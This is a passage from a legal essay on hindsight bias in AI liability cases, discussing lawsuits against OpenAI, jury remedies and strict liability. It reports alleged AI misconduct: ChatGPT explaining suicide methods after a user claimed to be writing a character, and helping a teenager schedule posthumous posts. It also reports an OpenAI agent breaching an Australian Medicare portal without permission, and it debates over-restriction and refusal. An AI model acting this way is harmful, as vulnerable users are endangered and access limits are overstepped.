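Of these precautions, refusing to explain suicide methods arguably burdens other users least. A novelist or student who is refused loses a little realism or has to look elsewhere, while a suicidal teenager may be spared information that makes death more likely. Even a high rate of mistaken refusals would be tolerable on this narrow subject. According to the complaint, ChatGPT resisted at least once, then continued after Adam said he was building a character. By then it had months of messages suggesting otherwise, so a system that took earlier conversations into account could have treated his explanation as doubtful without treating every novelist's that way.

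Ending the whole conversation is harder to judge. The lawyers argue that OpenAI already had this safeguard because ChatGPT blocked requests for copyrighted material, but their examples don't quite support that. In one, ChatGPT declined to supply the text of a book. In the other, it declined to make a picture of a public figure and offered to help with something else. These examples show that OpenAI could make the model refuse a request, which supports the case for refusing to explain methods, but they don't show a feature that ended conversations. Someone in crisis might also take a sudden ending as another rejection, or open a new chat.

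OpenAI announced parental controls, including alerts to parents, after the family sued. This proves that OpenAI could build them by the autumn of 2025 and suggests that it could have built them sooner. It is weaker evidence that the controls would have saved Adam. His lawyers call them superficial because parents have to find them and switch them on, and cite a Washington Post reporter who got past them in minutes. The family can argue that a better version was possible, but would then have to estimate the cost of that version, not the one OpenAI added.

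### The rule OpenAI replaced

The family's lawyers also allege that OpenAI removed a safeguard it already had. From July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse certain kinds of inappropriate content, including self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before it launched the model GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced those guidelines. The new ones told the model to give distressed users space to feel heard, to encourage them to seek support, and not to "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, two months before Adam's death, OpenAI moved suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

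A company that drops a precaution is in a worse position than one that never considered it, because it knows what the precaution cost, as Uber did with the second person in its test cars. The dates are also all before the death, so the family doesn't need to rely on anything OpenAI did afterwards.

But the old rule may not have banned all discussion of suicide, as the lawyers claim it did. The text they reproduce covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which need not include a frightened teenager's request for comfort. The newer rules still prohibited encouraging or enabling self-harm. If the chats are as the family alleges, ChatGPT broke the new rules as well as the old one, and a court would have to ask why a model that didn't follow one instruction would have followed another. The lawyers answer that the new instructions conflicted, because they required the model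 to keep talking about self-harm without making it worse.

OpenAI's motive matters because it affects how we judge the burden of the precaution. The family alleges that the company wanted to keep people talking. A kinder explanation is that OpenAI thought a flat refusal was a bad way to treat someone in distress. Emails and test results from early 2024 should show which reason the staff gave at the time, and whether anyone warned that the change could make the model too willing to go along with a suicidal user.

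In October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful or enjoyable for many users without such problems. The company was about to relax most of these restrictions. His message confirms that tighter limits were possible and that users disliked them, though he did not say how much. Judging the restrictions requires comparing the loss to all those users with the number of deaths the restrictions would prevent, even though a less enjoyable chatbot is a small loss beside a child's death.

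### Internal warnings

Staff who objected before anyone was hurt are among the best witnesses against the defence that the precautions seem obvious only in hindsight. The Raines' lawyers cite several, and allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation for GPT-4o into one week to launch a day before a Google event, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to look for dangerous behaviour. One employee said of the testing, "We basically failed at the process." Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the risks of highly capable AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

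These warnings predate the death by almost a year, but they are broad. Leike's team worked on catastrophic risks, and nothing the lawyers quote from him mentions suicide. The complaint that testing was rushed could be made about any harm GPT-4o caused, so it supports a claim of carelessness here only if longer testing would have revealed this danger.

In August 2025, OpenAI published test results for its next model, GPT-5, with GPT-4o for comparison. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single question, but 73.5% when the tests had several rounds of conversation. The plaintiffs' lawyers infer from these results that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions before releasing it.

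The 73.5% figure came after Adam Raine's death, but OpenAI could have run the test before. People have long conversations with ChatGPT every day, so OpenAI didn't need to foresee his death to have a reason to test them. The test would also have shown problems with other dangerous subjects, which makes it closer to a general fix than to a measure chosen to suit one accident. Of the precautions the family says OpenAI left out, this one seems the most clearly cheap and obvious, if the inference about the earlier testing is right. It is less certain that OpenAI would have found a good remedy in time, but a developer that knows about a weakness can at least warn parents or limit long conversations about self-harm while it looks for one.

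On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that it had learned this "over time". The date it learned this could decide the case. An internal message about the problem from January 2025 would be powerful evidence, because the family alleges the same failure. If staff only discovered the problem in July, a message from then would not show that they knew about it in April, although they might still have been careless for not finding out earlier.

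Even a specific, early warning has to be weighed against the other concerns staff raised at the time. Suppose staff warned of 40 dangers before a launch, and one of them occurred. If the other 39 were just as urgent and each would have taken a month to fix, management had to choose, and its choice may have been sensible. If there were only three warnings, or if the person who gave the warning had proposed a fix that took an afternoon, ignoring the warning is much harder to excuse. The developer has the full list of warnings, so it is fair to expect the developer to produce it.

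Companies may respond to such lawsuits by discouraging staff from writing down their worries. A court can reduce that temptation by giving a company credit when its managers considered and answered a warning, even if their answer turned out wrong. A file with no warnings should not be very reassuring, especially if former employees say they raised concerns.

Whistleblowers also feature in suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Hindsight is less likely to distort how a judge assesses this accusation, because the judge can compare dated records of what the company told the public and what its staff told each other in the same month, without estimating how likely any particular death was.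 The judge could still read too much into an old worry because a child later died.

### The San Francisco cases and the deaths that came later

In February 2026 a judge put 12 lawsuits over ChatGPT, including the one by Adam's parents, into one coordinated proceeding and paused them until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported the plan and the Raines opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman. The Raine case does not appear to have a trial date.

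The two sides also dispute whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because product liability law applies stricter standards than negligence. Courts have disagreed on this question for social media. The National Law Review contrasts a California judge who considered Facebook more like a service with a federal court that examined each feature separately. The Raines have sued under both product liability and negligence, so they could still argue that OpenAI was careless if they lost this point.

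A newer case in the group shows how much the date of a death matters. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, a year after Adam. His family alleges that he asked ChatGPT in March whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. On the day he died, it allegedly helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions in which the chatbot discussed ancient philosophy with his son.

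By then OpenAI had read the Raines' complaint, admitted that its safeguards weakened in long conversations, published the 73.5% result and begun to estimate users' ages. These events came too late to show what OpenAI could have foreseen in Adam's case, but they came before Mathias's. If the Habibs' account is accurate, OpenAI will find it very hard to claim that the danger was unclear, and the argument should be about which measures it had since added and why they failed.

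The measures still need to be judged separately. The Habibs say they never worried about ChatGPT, so they might not have switched on an optional parental control. To send an ambulance to the right address in Lebanon, OpenAI would have needed to know where the user was and whom to contact, and a false alarm could bring the police to a family's door. Refusing to help schedule posthumous messages for a child who had talked about suicide would not have depended on the parents, the user's location or an emergency contact. Someone could plausibly have thought of this measure beforehand, even though it sounds specific to this death, because a goodbye message is a widely known warning sign. A model that could follow a discussion of Stoic philosophy could presumably recognise one.

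### An agent in an Australian Medicare portal

Some of the disputed precautions don't concern conversations. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*) that nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

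The prime minister thought the effects were small, so outcome bias can't explain much of his criticism, but hindsight bias still could. An obvious precaution would be to keep agents out of systems they have no permission to enter. Whether that is cheap depends on how the developer does it. Blocking every unfamiliar website would prevent much of the work people want agents to do. Requiring a person's approval before an agent gets past a login or an access control would interrupt far fewer tasks, although the agent or the software around it would have to recognise the barrier.

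Whether OpenAI should have seen the danger depends on what its agents had done before June. The attorneys general cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that agents can commit computer crimes. Iowa has brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. A similar incident before June would have been a warning and would make a missing access limit look careless by the standards of the time, while a later one would show only that the problem was real.

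OpenAI's delay in telling the government is easier to judge. A notice could not have prevented the breach, but it would have let officials check what the agent had reached and close the gap before anyone else used it. Sending one would have taken almost no effort, and the need for it did not depend on a forecast, because the breach had already happened. OpenAI would have a good excuse for the months before it discovered what its agent had done if it could show that its monitoring was reasonable, but it would have no good excuse for a long silence after the discovery.

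## What can courts do to judge care without hindsight?

The jurors in the ChatGPT cases will know that somebody died, but they will be legally required to judge OpenAI on what it could have known beforehand. Roese and Vohs (2012) note that many nations have such a rule. A judge can make the rule easier to follow by helping jurors imagine the situation before the accident, keeping later knowledge out of the courtroom, or giving jurors a standard set in advance. Some of these remedies work fairly well in experiments, but any of them can also protect a company that was careless.

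### Warnings and alternative endings

Knowing about hindsight bias doesn't protect jurors from it. In early experiments that Peters reviews, researchers warned people about the bias, urged them to try harder or paid them modestly for correct answers, and none of this helped much. Some judges still think jurors need no help. Stetson University's *I'm not a doctor but I'm here to help* (2025) describes a case under Idaho's rules of evidence in which a patient had a massive stroke and the hospital's medical expert explained the perils of hindsight to the jury. The court thought this explanation unnecessary because the average juror already knows that "hindsight is 20/20".

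Asking people to give evidence for each possible outcome works better against hindsight bias. In 1988, Hal Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a patient's case history and asked how likely each of three diagnoses was. Those who already knew the correct diagnosis rated it as more likely than the others did. When the neuropsychologists first had to list one piece of evidence for each diagnosis, this effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Arguing for a different outcome probably makes people notice facts that their explanation of the known outcome left out.

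In 1994, Lowe and Reckers tried a similar exercise with members of a jury pool in Phoenix, Arizona, who rated the work of a company's auditors. The average rating was 4.91 among people who knew of no outcome and 2.97 among those who knew the company had gone bankrupt. A third group knew of the bankruptcy, but first estimated the chances of better outcomes and came up with one of their own. Their average rating was 4.21, so the exercise removed about two-thirds of the gap.

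The technique can also overcorrect. Nario and Branscombe found that explaining one alternative ending eliminated the bias, but explaining several produced estimates lower than those of people who didn't know the outcome. Consider again the developer that could reasonably leave out a $1 million fix if the chance of failure was below 5%. Suppose informed people would have put the chance at 6% beforehand, so leaving out the fix was careless. Jurors who had invented several harmless endings might put it at 4% and clear the developer.

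Considering alternative outcomes may not help judges either. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, cites a 1997 experiment in which it made no difference to practising state judges. He also doubts that a court would let a lawyer give jurors a written exercise, so he prefers a spoken instruction.

The wording of jury instructions seems to matter. Clarkson and colleagues (2002) tested two instructions in a case against an auditor. The weaker one defined hindsight bias and mentioned that jurors had shown it before, but had no effect. The stronger one added examples of facts the auditor could not have known, such as a deepening recession, and a statement that using them was "certainly inappropriate and unfair". It reduced the bias, perhaps because jurors need to know which facts to set aside. But it also sounds rather as if the judge had taken the auditor's side, which could explain part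 of the effect.

Conklin suspected that earlier instructions had failed because they came after the facts. He recruited 132 Americans online and gave each one of two short cases. In one, a speaker's supporters killed two politicians, and in the other, a prank gave an elderly man a heart attack. Half the participants first read a warning that people overestimate the likelihood of things they know happened. On average, this half put the likelihood of injury at 41.9%, compared with 56.0% for the others.

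That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but Conklin had no group that estimated the likelihood without knowing the outcome. The warning may have removed a bias, or it may have pushed people's estimates below what they would have given in foresight.

Defence lawyers can warn jurors too. In a 1998 experiment by Stallard and Worthington, knowing the outcome raised findings of negligence from 29% to 57%, but only to 37% when the defence lawyer's closing speech asked jurors not to second-guess the defendant. Pitera (2006), a trial consultant, likewise reports that mock jurors found negligence less often when the defence described a plausible alternative outcome and kept returning to what people knew at the time, though she gives no figures. But a good closing speech should win votes for the defence whether or not jurors are biased, so these results may overstate how much the lawyers'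 arguments reduced the bias.

In a trial over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, a judge could combine the features that seem to help. Before the evidence begins, the judge could tell jurors what OpenAI's reviewers did not know in June 2025: the shooting, the second account, and whatever investigators later learned about Van Rootselaar. At the end, the judge could have jurors state on a written verdict form which facts in the file suggested an attack and which suggested an angry user who would do nothing. In fairness to the families, the judge should add that OpenAI is also responsible for what it would have learned by taking reasonable care.

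### Deciding about care before hearing about the harm

A court can delay telling jurors about the harm instead of asking them to ignore it. In a bifurcated trial, the jury first hears about the defendant's conduct and decides on liability. It hears about the injuries only if it finds the defendant liable. Horowitz and Bordens found in 1990 that defendants in mock trials won more often this way, although the plaintiffs who won received more money.

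More wins for defendants in bifurcated trials could mean that jurors are less biased or simply that the format favors defendants. To test this, Matt Groebe, a doctoral student in psychology, compared bifurcated trials with decisions made in foresight and reported the results in The Jury Expert. He had students read one of three transcripts based on the bridge experiment. In the planning hearing, 41% wanted to require a winter operator. In an ordinary trial after the flood, 95% found the city liable. In a bifurcated trial, where the transcript left out how bad the damage was, 54% found it liable.

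Groebe concludes that bifurcation essentially eliminated hindsight bias, because the difference between 41% and 54% was not statistically significant. A safer conclusion is that it removed about three-quarters of the gap, since an experiment of ordinary size can easily miss a 13-point difference. The groups' estimates of the chance of a flood did not differ significantly either. The full story of the damage may therefore have caused mainly outcome bias, with students condemning the decision more but not thinking the flood much likelier. If so, a warning about probabilities would not be enough, and withholding the details might be the better remedy.

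In Groebe's second study, everyone read the bifurcated version, but he influenced how much damage they imagined. Some first read about a flood that did little damage and then described the most likely damage to the plaintiff's shop. Others read about severe floods in Nashville and described the worst damage they could think of. In the first group, 52% found the city liable, compared with 76% in the second. Jurors know that people rarely sue over nothing, so they will guess that harm occurred, and if they imagine severe harm, bifurcation can lose much of its benefit.

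Bifurcation would suit a dispute like the one over PocketOS. A court could describe Railway's API and its customers' scripts without revealing whether the agent deleted a test file or a company's whole database. Bifurcation would help much less in the Raine case. The parents would be in court claiming wrongful death, and the evidence about OpenAI's conduct consists largely of conversations about suicide, so most jurors would imagine a severe outcome.

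Conklin adds that bifurcation costs more and may force witnesses to testify twice. It can also deprive plaintiffs of the most natural way to explain their case. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* retells the 1959 accident in Buffalo that inspired the bridge experiment, in which two drifting freighters hit a bridge that nobody had raised in time. It says that plaintiffs' lawyers "shudder" at having to tell that story without the ships or the ice. Bifurcation can also keep useful evidence from the jury because, as Wittlin argues, an accident can be evidence of what the defendant did. If the developer's logs are missing, a jury that knows nothing of the accident may have little evidence to consider.

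Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler proposed a more unusual version in 1998, in which jurors would sometimes decide which option was right before learning which one the defendant took. In their example, a food factory can treat its waste with a chemical that reduces the risk of infection but increases the risk of cancer. The method works only if either choice could have led to a lawsuit.

Courts might be able to hide the outcome from juries in cases about AI companies' referrals to the police. A company that reports too few users may be sued by the families of people a user killed, while one that reports too many may be sued by users who had a frightening visit from the police. A jury could hear what the company's reviewers saw and decide whether the user should have been reported, without knowing which kind of plaintiff had sued. This would test the company's rule fairly, but it would be almost impossible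 in a case as famous as Tumbler Ridge.

### Experts on the options that nobody took

Even jurors who put the accident out of their minds need to know what else the developer could have done and what it would have cost. An expert can list the measures engineers had available before the accident, including those against failures that never happened, and estimate the burden of each. This resembles the exercise that helped the Phoenix jury pool, but adds figures. No one seems to have directly tested whether such testimony reduces hindsight bias, so the case for it rests on the success of similar exercises and on jurors' need for the information.

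If the developer with ten possible failures went to trial over the seventh, a defence expert could describe the fixes for the other nine, and the plaintiff's expert could point to the general fix. Either expert's testimony would give the jury more to consider than a single cheap fix. In the Raine case, useful testimony would cover how many conversations each possible threshold would have interrupted in early 2025, and which alternatives OpenAI's staff had proposed by then.

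Hindsight can bias expert witnesses too. In Conklin's example, a medical expert who already knows that a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour is more likely to think the radiologist should have spotted it. A court could give an expert on AI only the records from before the accident and ask for written recommendations before revealing what happened. This is fairly easy because most of a developer's logs and messages are dated. When the accident is well known, the expert could instead assess several similar files without knowing which one led to the lawsuit.

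Sanchirico mentions that in 2002 Worthington and colleagues, who had studied the litigation over silicone breast implants, proposed that courts appoint panels of scientists. A panel would be expensive, but 33 coordinated lawsuits could share one. It would be harder to find people who understand the safeguards at a leading AI company and have never worked for it or a competitor.

How an expert presents the evidence can also add to the bias. Conklin cites a 2006 study in which computer animations of an accident produced more than twice the hindsight effect of a text with a diagram. Nobody seems to have tested the AI equivalent, such as a scrolling replay of the chat that preceded a death, with its worst lines highlighted. An expert who shows such a replay could also show what a reviewer would have seen at the time, perhaps one flag in a queue of several thousand. If the system sent no flags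 to reviewers, the jury should see that too.

### Fixes made after the accident

A safeguard that a company adds after an accident is persuasive evidence for the plaintiff, because it shows that the safeguard was possible and looks like an admission of fault. Lawyers call such a safeguard a subsequent remedial measure if it would have made the accident less likely. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs cannot use one to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. They may use it for other purposes, such as proving that the measure was feasible if the defendant denies it.

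The traditional reason for the rule is that companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. Rachlinski (2000), in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts*, adds that excluding evidence of these measures keeps courts from making hindsight bias worse. He concedes that exclusion keeps some relevant evidence from the jury, and could be an overreaction if the bias has only a small effect.

Whether a jury can treat a safety change as proof of negligence depends largely on when the change was made. In a federal lawsuit over PocketOS, the jury could not treat Railway's new 48-hour delay as proof of negligence, but it could consider the undo feature the dashboard already had. If OpenAI loosened its threshold for police referrals before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Rule 407 would not exclude that change either. OpenAI added parental controls in the autumn of 2025, after Adam Raine's death but before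 Mathias Habib's, so they are a later measure in the Raine case and an existing one in the Habib case.

Many federal courts also distinguish a repair from an investigation into what went wrong. On that view, the rule would cover a new limit on long conversations but not a report explaining why the old safeguards failed. The distinction is sensible because a report may reveal what staff knew before the accident. But investigators also know the outcome, so a judge should separate the old emails they found from their opinion that the danger was obvious.

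California's rule is narrower. Section 1151 of its Evidence Code excludes later measures as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct" and does not mention defective products. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man injured in an off-road vehicle blamed its aluminium gearbox, which the manufacturer had since switched to iron. The state's supreme court let the jury hear about the switch because a strict product liability claim does not depend on culpable conduct. It also thought a mass producer was unlikely to forgo improving its product, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep the improvement out of one trial.

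San Francisco has both a federal and a state court hearing cases against OpenAI, so the same later safeguard can be proof in one building and not in the other:

| Court in San Francisco | Can a later fix help prove negligence? | Can it help prove a product defect? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal court, under Rule 407 | No | No |
| State court, under section 1151 and *Ault* | No | Yes |

The Raines and the other coordinated plaintiffs are in the state court. Michigan Public (2026) reported that seven Tumbler Ridge families filed in the federal court, alleging both negligence and a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and their deaths led to cases in both courts. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the state case is about her death and the federal case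 about his, and both include negligence and strict liability claims. Federal courts generally use their own rules of evidence even when state law governs the claim, so two juries could judge the same chatbot on different evidence.

The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service therefore affects both the standard of liability and the evidence a jury may hear. Focal News reports that OpenAI argues ChatGPT is a service. If OpenAI wins that argument, the strict product liability claims will fail, and the plaintiffs will also lose their main way to tell a state jury about later safeguards.

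If the product claims survive, the jury may hear about the parental controls when considering a product defect and then have to disregard them when considering negligence. A judge can instruct jurors to do this, but the experiments on hindsight give little reason to expect the instruction to work. The court could have the jury decide the negligence claim first, or the plaintiffs could drop that claim. The reasoning in *Ault* fits OpenAI well, since a company with more than a billion users and dozens of lawsuits has ample reason to add safeguards whatever the evidence rule. Admitting the evidence is therefore unlikely to discourage repairs, but jurors may still mistake something OpenAI learned from a death for something it knew beforehand.

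### Standards set before the accident

Perhaps jurors should not have to estimate how likely an accident was before it happened. Rachlinski (1998), in *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight*, argued that the law had already adapted to hindsight bias, partly by relying on standards that existed before the accident. As Peters summarises the argument, warnings, special verdict forms and bifurcation could not remove the bias completely, and the exercises that worked best in experiments were too intrusive for a courtroom. But a juror can decide whether a doctor did what other doctors did without estimating how likely the harm was.

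Rachlinski's best example of courts avoiding hindsight was medical malpractice, where they traditionally accepted the profession's custom as the standard of care. Mississippi's supreme court explicitly defended this in 1985 as a way to avoid judging doctors in hindsight. In most other fields, custom is only evidence of reasonable care, as in *The T.J. Hooper*. Rachlinski regretted this and wanted courts to rely on custom more often.

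He accepted that some customs are poor guides, especially if the people at risk know too little or cannot bargain with the industry. A software company choosing a cloud host can ask about backups and choose another provider, so competition may produce reasonable customs. But the children at the school in Tumbler Ridge had no dealings with OpenAI, and competition would give AI companies little reason to report dangerous users. Custom should therefore carry more weight in a dispute like PocketOS's than in the families' case.

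Medical malpractice law is also moving away from custom. In Medical Economics' *The new standard for medical malpractice* (2025), the law professor Daniel Aaron explains that the American Law Institute's new restatement of malpractice law puts more weight on medical evidence than on what most doctors do. This could expose doctors to more hindsight bias, but it stops a profession from defending an outdated practice merely because it is common.

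Solomon proposes a middle ground, in which courts presume that certain statutes, regulations, customs and market practices reflect reasonable care. For example, courts could presume that an AI developer took reasonable care if it followed a detailed testing standard. Jurors would then start from a standard written before the accident, and a plaintiff could still rebut the presumption by showing that the developer knew of a danger the standard missed.

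Patent law offers another model, because an invention must be non-obvious to be patented and most inventions look obvious afterwards. Rachlinski's 2000 article explains that courts look for signs that hindsight can't easily distort, such as whether the invention met a long-felt need. A court judging an AI safeguard could similarly ask whether, before the accident, anyone had requested it, a competitor had installed it, or somebody had tried it and given up. This evidence could favor either side, and most of it would be in dated records.

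According to Rachlinski, judges are better at protecting defendants from jurors' hindsight than from their own. His example is the law on trustees, where judges usually decide the facts themselves and have often blamed trustees for investments that later lost money. Conklin quotes a 1931 case in which a New Jersey court punished executors for not selling an estate's shares before the crash of 1929. The court said it had been "common knowledge" that a crash "was almost sure to occur", but if that were true, share prices would have fallen sooner. AI developers might therefore not be safer without a jury.

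Company directors get the strongest protection. Under the business judgment rule, courts usually do not hold them liable for a decision that turned out badly if they informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. The protection depends on how they made the decision, and in 1985 Delaware's supreme court denied it to directors who had approved the sale of their company after a short oral presentation. Schwarcz (2024) argues in *Corporate Governance and Risk-taking* that the rule should cover managers whose statistical methods reasonably justified a risk beforehand, even if the company then failed.

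The rule may protect OpenAI's directors from claims that their decisions harmed the company, but it gives OpenAI no defence against the Raines. A court could borrow its approach by asking whether a developer tested for the danger, considered alternatives and recorded its reasons. Hindsight affects the answers to these questions less than it affects an estimate of risk. But adopting the whole rule would go too far. Shareholders choose to invest, share the profits from risky decisions and can spread their money across companies, while a person injured by an AI system may have done none of these things. A good-faith standard would also excuse a developer that sincerely but unreasonably believed its product was safe. Arkes and the law professor Cindy Schipani considered such a standard for doctors in 1994 and recommended bifurcation instead.

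### What nobody could have discovered

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive limits the use of hindsight in claims over defective products, which include software and AI. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is normally liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care, but it can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the relevant time.

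That test is demanding. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, on a similar defence in the previous directive, that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced available, as long as it was accessible. An AI company could not excuse itself by pointing to its own ignorance or its competitors' usual practice. The test also covers knowledge that becomes available after launch, for as long as the manufacturer controls the product. A company usually keeps control of a chatbot while it continues to update it.

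Suppose OpenAI released a chatbot in Europe in 2027 whose safeguards weakened in long conversations. The defence would almost certainly fail, because anyone could discover the weakness by having long conversations with the chatbot. The defence might succeed if the defect came from a property of language models that no available method could reveal. It depends on whether the defect could have been discovered, so the court would not need to decide whether anyone could have predicted a particular user's death.

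The defence excludes later knowledge of the danger, but it does not cover whether a safeguard was affordable. The directive partly addresses this by providing that a product is not defective merely because a better product or an update exists. A court could still consider a later update alongside other evidence, so this provision protects developers less than Rule 407 does.

### What the plaintiff cannot see

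All these protections assume that the court can find out what the developer knew, but the developer holds most of the evidence. The rational use of outcomes that Sanchirico describes applies only when the defendant was in a better position to assess the risk and might not reveal what it learned. Both conditions could easily hold for an AI company. A jury that must ignore the outcome and never sees the internal test results may know less about the risk than it could have inferred from the outcome alone.

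Plaintiffs may have to ask a judge to order a company to hand over those records. Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* reports that authors in a copyright case had to do this to seek documents about models OpenAI was developing. OpenAI objected that the request was burdensome and the documents irrelevant. That objection may have been reasonable there, but in a safety case the equivalent documents could show whether anyone had tested for the danger. In the Raine case, the family says OpenAI already had the tools, but only OpenAI's records can show how well they worked and why the company used them as it did.

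Defendants also have advantages that the hindsight experiments leave out. Peters cites a Californian study in which only one in ten negligently injured patients filed a claim. In another study, defendants won 58% of the malpractice trials that their own insurer's consultants had classed as "indefensible". He warns that removing a bias that helps plaintiffs, while leaving those that help defendants, could make the courts less accurate overall. These figures come from medicine, and an AI company can't count on the sympathy that jurors may feel for a doctor. They are still a good reason to be wary of blunt remedies for hindsight bias.

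The bluntest option is to raise the standard of proof. Some scholars have suggested requiring plaintiffs to prove negligence by "clear and convincing" evidence instead of the usual "more likely than not." This would protect a developer who had no warning, but it would equally protect one who ignored a warning and kept poor records. Rachlinski objects that it would leave the bias itself in place and could correct for it too much or too little.

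A court can make a developer's protection against hindsight bias depend on disclosure. Under the EU directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Similarly, if OpenAI wants a strong jury warning about hindsight or a separate trial on its conduct, an American judge could first require it to produce the test results, staff warnings and list of rejected safeguards from before the death. If a developer has destroyed such records to keep them from the plaintiff, the judge can let the jury infer that they would have helped the plaintiff.

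## Would strict liability avoid the problem?

Strict liability could avoid much of the trouble with hindsight because courts would not have to ask whether the developer was careless. A developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it took every reasonable precaution, so nobody has to decide after an accident which safeguard was cheap and obvious. The developer compares costs and benefits beforehand, and it has a reason to do so honestly because it will pay for the harm its mistakes cause.

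*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) is the standard economic comparison of the two rules. Under negligence, a driver is liable only when careless, so he will drive carefully but may still go out on a whim, because the remaining risk falls on pedestrians. A driver who must pay for every accident under strict liability also considers whether the trip is worth the risk. For simplicity, Shavell assumed that courts have no difficulty telling whether someone took due care, but hindsight bias is a reason to drop that assumption.

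Suppose an AI failure has a 2% chance each year and would cause a $20 million loss, so the expected loss is $400,000 a year. A safeguard that halves the chance would save $200,000 a year on average but cost $300,000, so the developer should leave it out.

| Rule | Developer's expected cost without the safeguard | Developer's expected cost with it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $400,000 | $500,000 | Leave it out |
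| Negligence, jury judges correctly | $0 | $300,000 | Leave it out |
| Negligence, jury always blames the omission | $400,000 | $300,000 | Install it |

In the last row, the developer buys a safeguard that costs more than it saves, because having it protects the developer from liability for the accidents that still happen. Strict liability removes that distortion and also compensates the victims, who would get nothing from a jury that judged correctly. But the developer would install the safeguard only if it expected to lose more than three-quarters of such cases, and in the bridge experiment only 57% of the students who knew about the flood found the city liable. Hindsight bias may therefore lead to unfair verdicts more often than to wasteful safeguards.

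### Treating AI like dynamite

American law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat frontier AI development the same way. After a car accident, he says, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects courts to ask similarly narrow questions about AI, so a company that did the usual testing could escape liability for releasing a model it did not understand. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer law review article, Weil adds that current law does not count a decision not to build the system as a reasonable precaution.

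The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He points to a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour. If he is right, plaintiffs can argue after any accident that the developer could have protected the model's users by not releasing it. The burden of that precaution is the loss of everything useful the model does, which is hard for a jury to picture while hearing about one victim.

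Strict liability for dangerous activities doesn't entirely remove foreseeability either. As Weil describes it, the rule covers only foreseeable harms that come from the activity's inherent danger. A court must also find that the activity creates a highly significant risk even when everyone is careful, and a judge deciding this after a disaster can easily overestimate the risk. A legislature could decide beforehand which systems the rule covers. Weil favours early legislation partly for another reason, so that developers would know they were liable before the first case reached a court.

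Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could clearly define where strict liability should begin. A model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself is more dangerous than one that finds weaknesses in complicated code, which is more dangerous than one that finds them in simple code. These models differ only in how much risk they create, so a judge choosing the threshold would have to make the kind of risk estimate that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

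### Benefits that go to other people

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause although they receive only part of the benefit. He gives the example of a company deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Suppose, with invented figures, that the answers are worth $5 million a year to users and their families, that the company earns $200,000 from them, and that people who misuse the information suffer $1 million of harm. Answering is worthwhile overall, but under strict liability the company would lose $800,000, so it would make the model refuse. Under negligence, it could answer without being liable, as long as the court agreed that answering was reasonable.

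Weil replies that if AI's benefits exceed its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm through higher prices. That works when the people who benefit also pay, but many chatbot users pay nothing, and some benefits go to people who never use chatbots. Weil and Shavell, in later work that Ramakrishnan quotes, both suggest that governments subsidise such benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the company's decision about any particular kind of question. In the example, a $5 million grant for AI research would leave the company with just as much reason to refuse questions about doses. A subsidy for each useful answer would work, but somebody would have to measure what the answers were worth.

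The comparison depends on courts counting benefits to other people when they apply negligence law, which Perry found they rarely do. A jury that ignored the $5 million and thought only about the person who took an overdose would push the company towards refusal under either rule. Ramakrishnan accepts that judges may need to dismiss many such claims early to protect useful services. Negligence therefore preserves these benefits better than strict liability mainly where judges are willing to dismiss claims before they reach a jury.

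### Changing negligence instead

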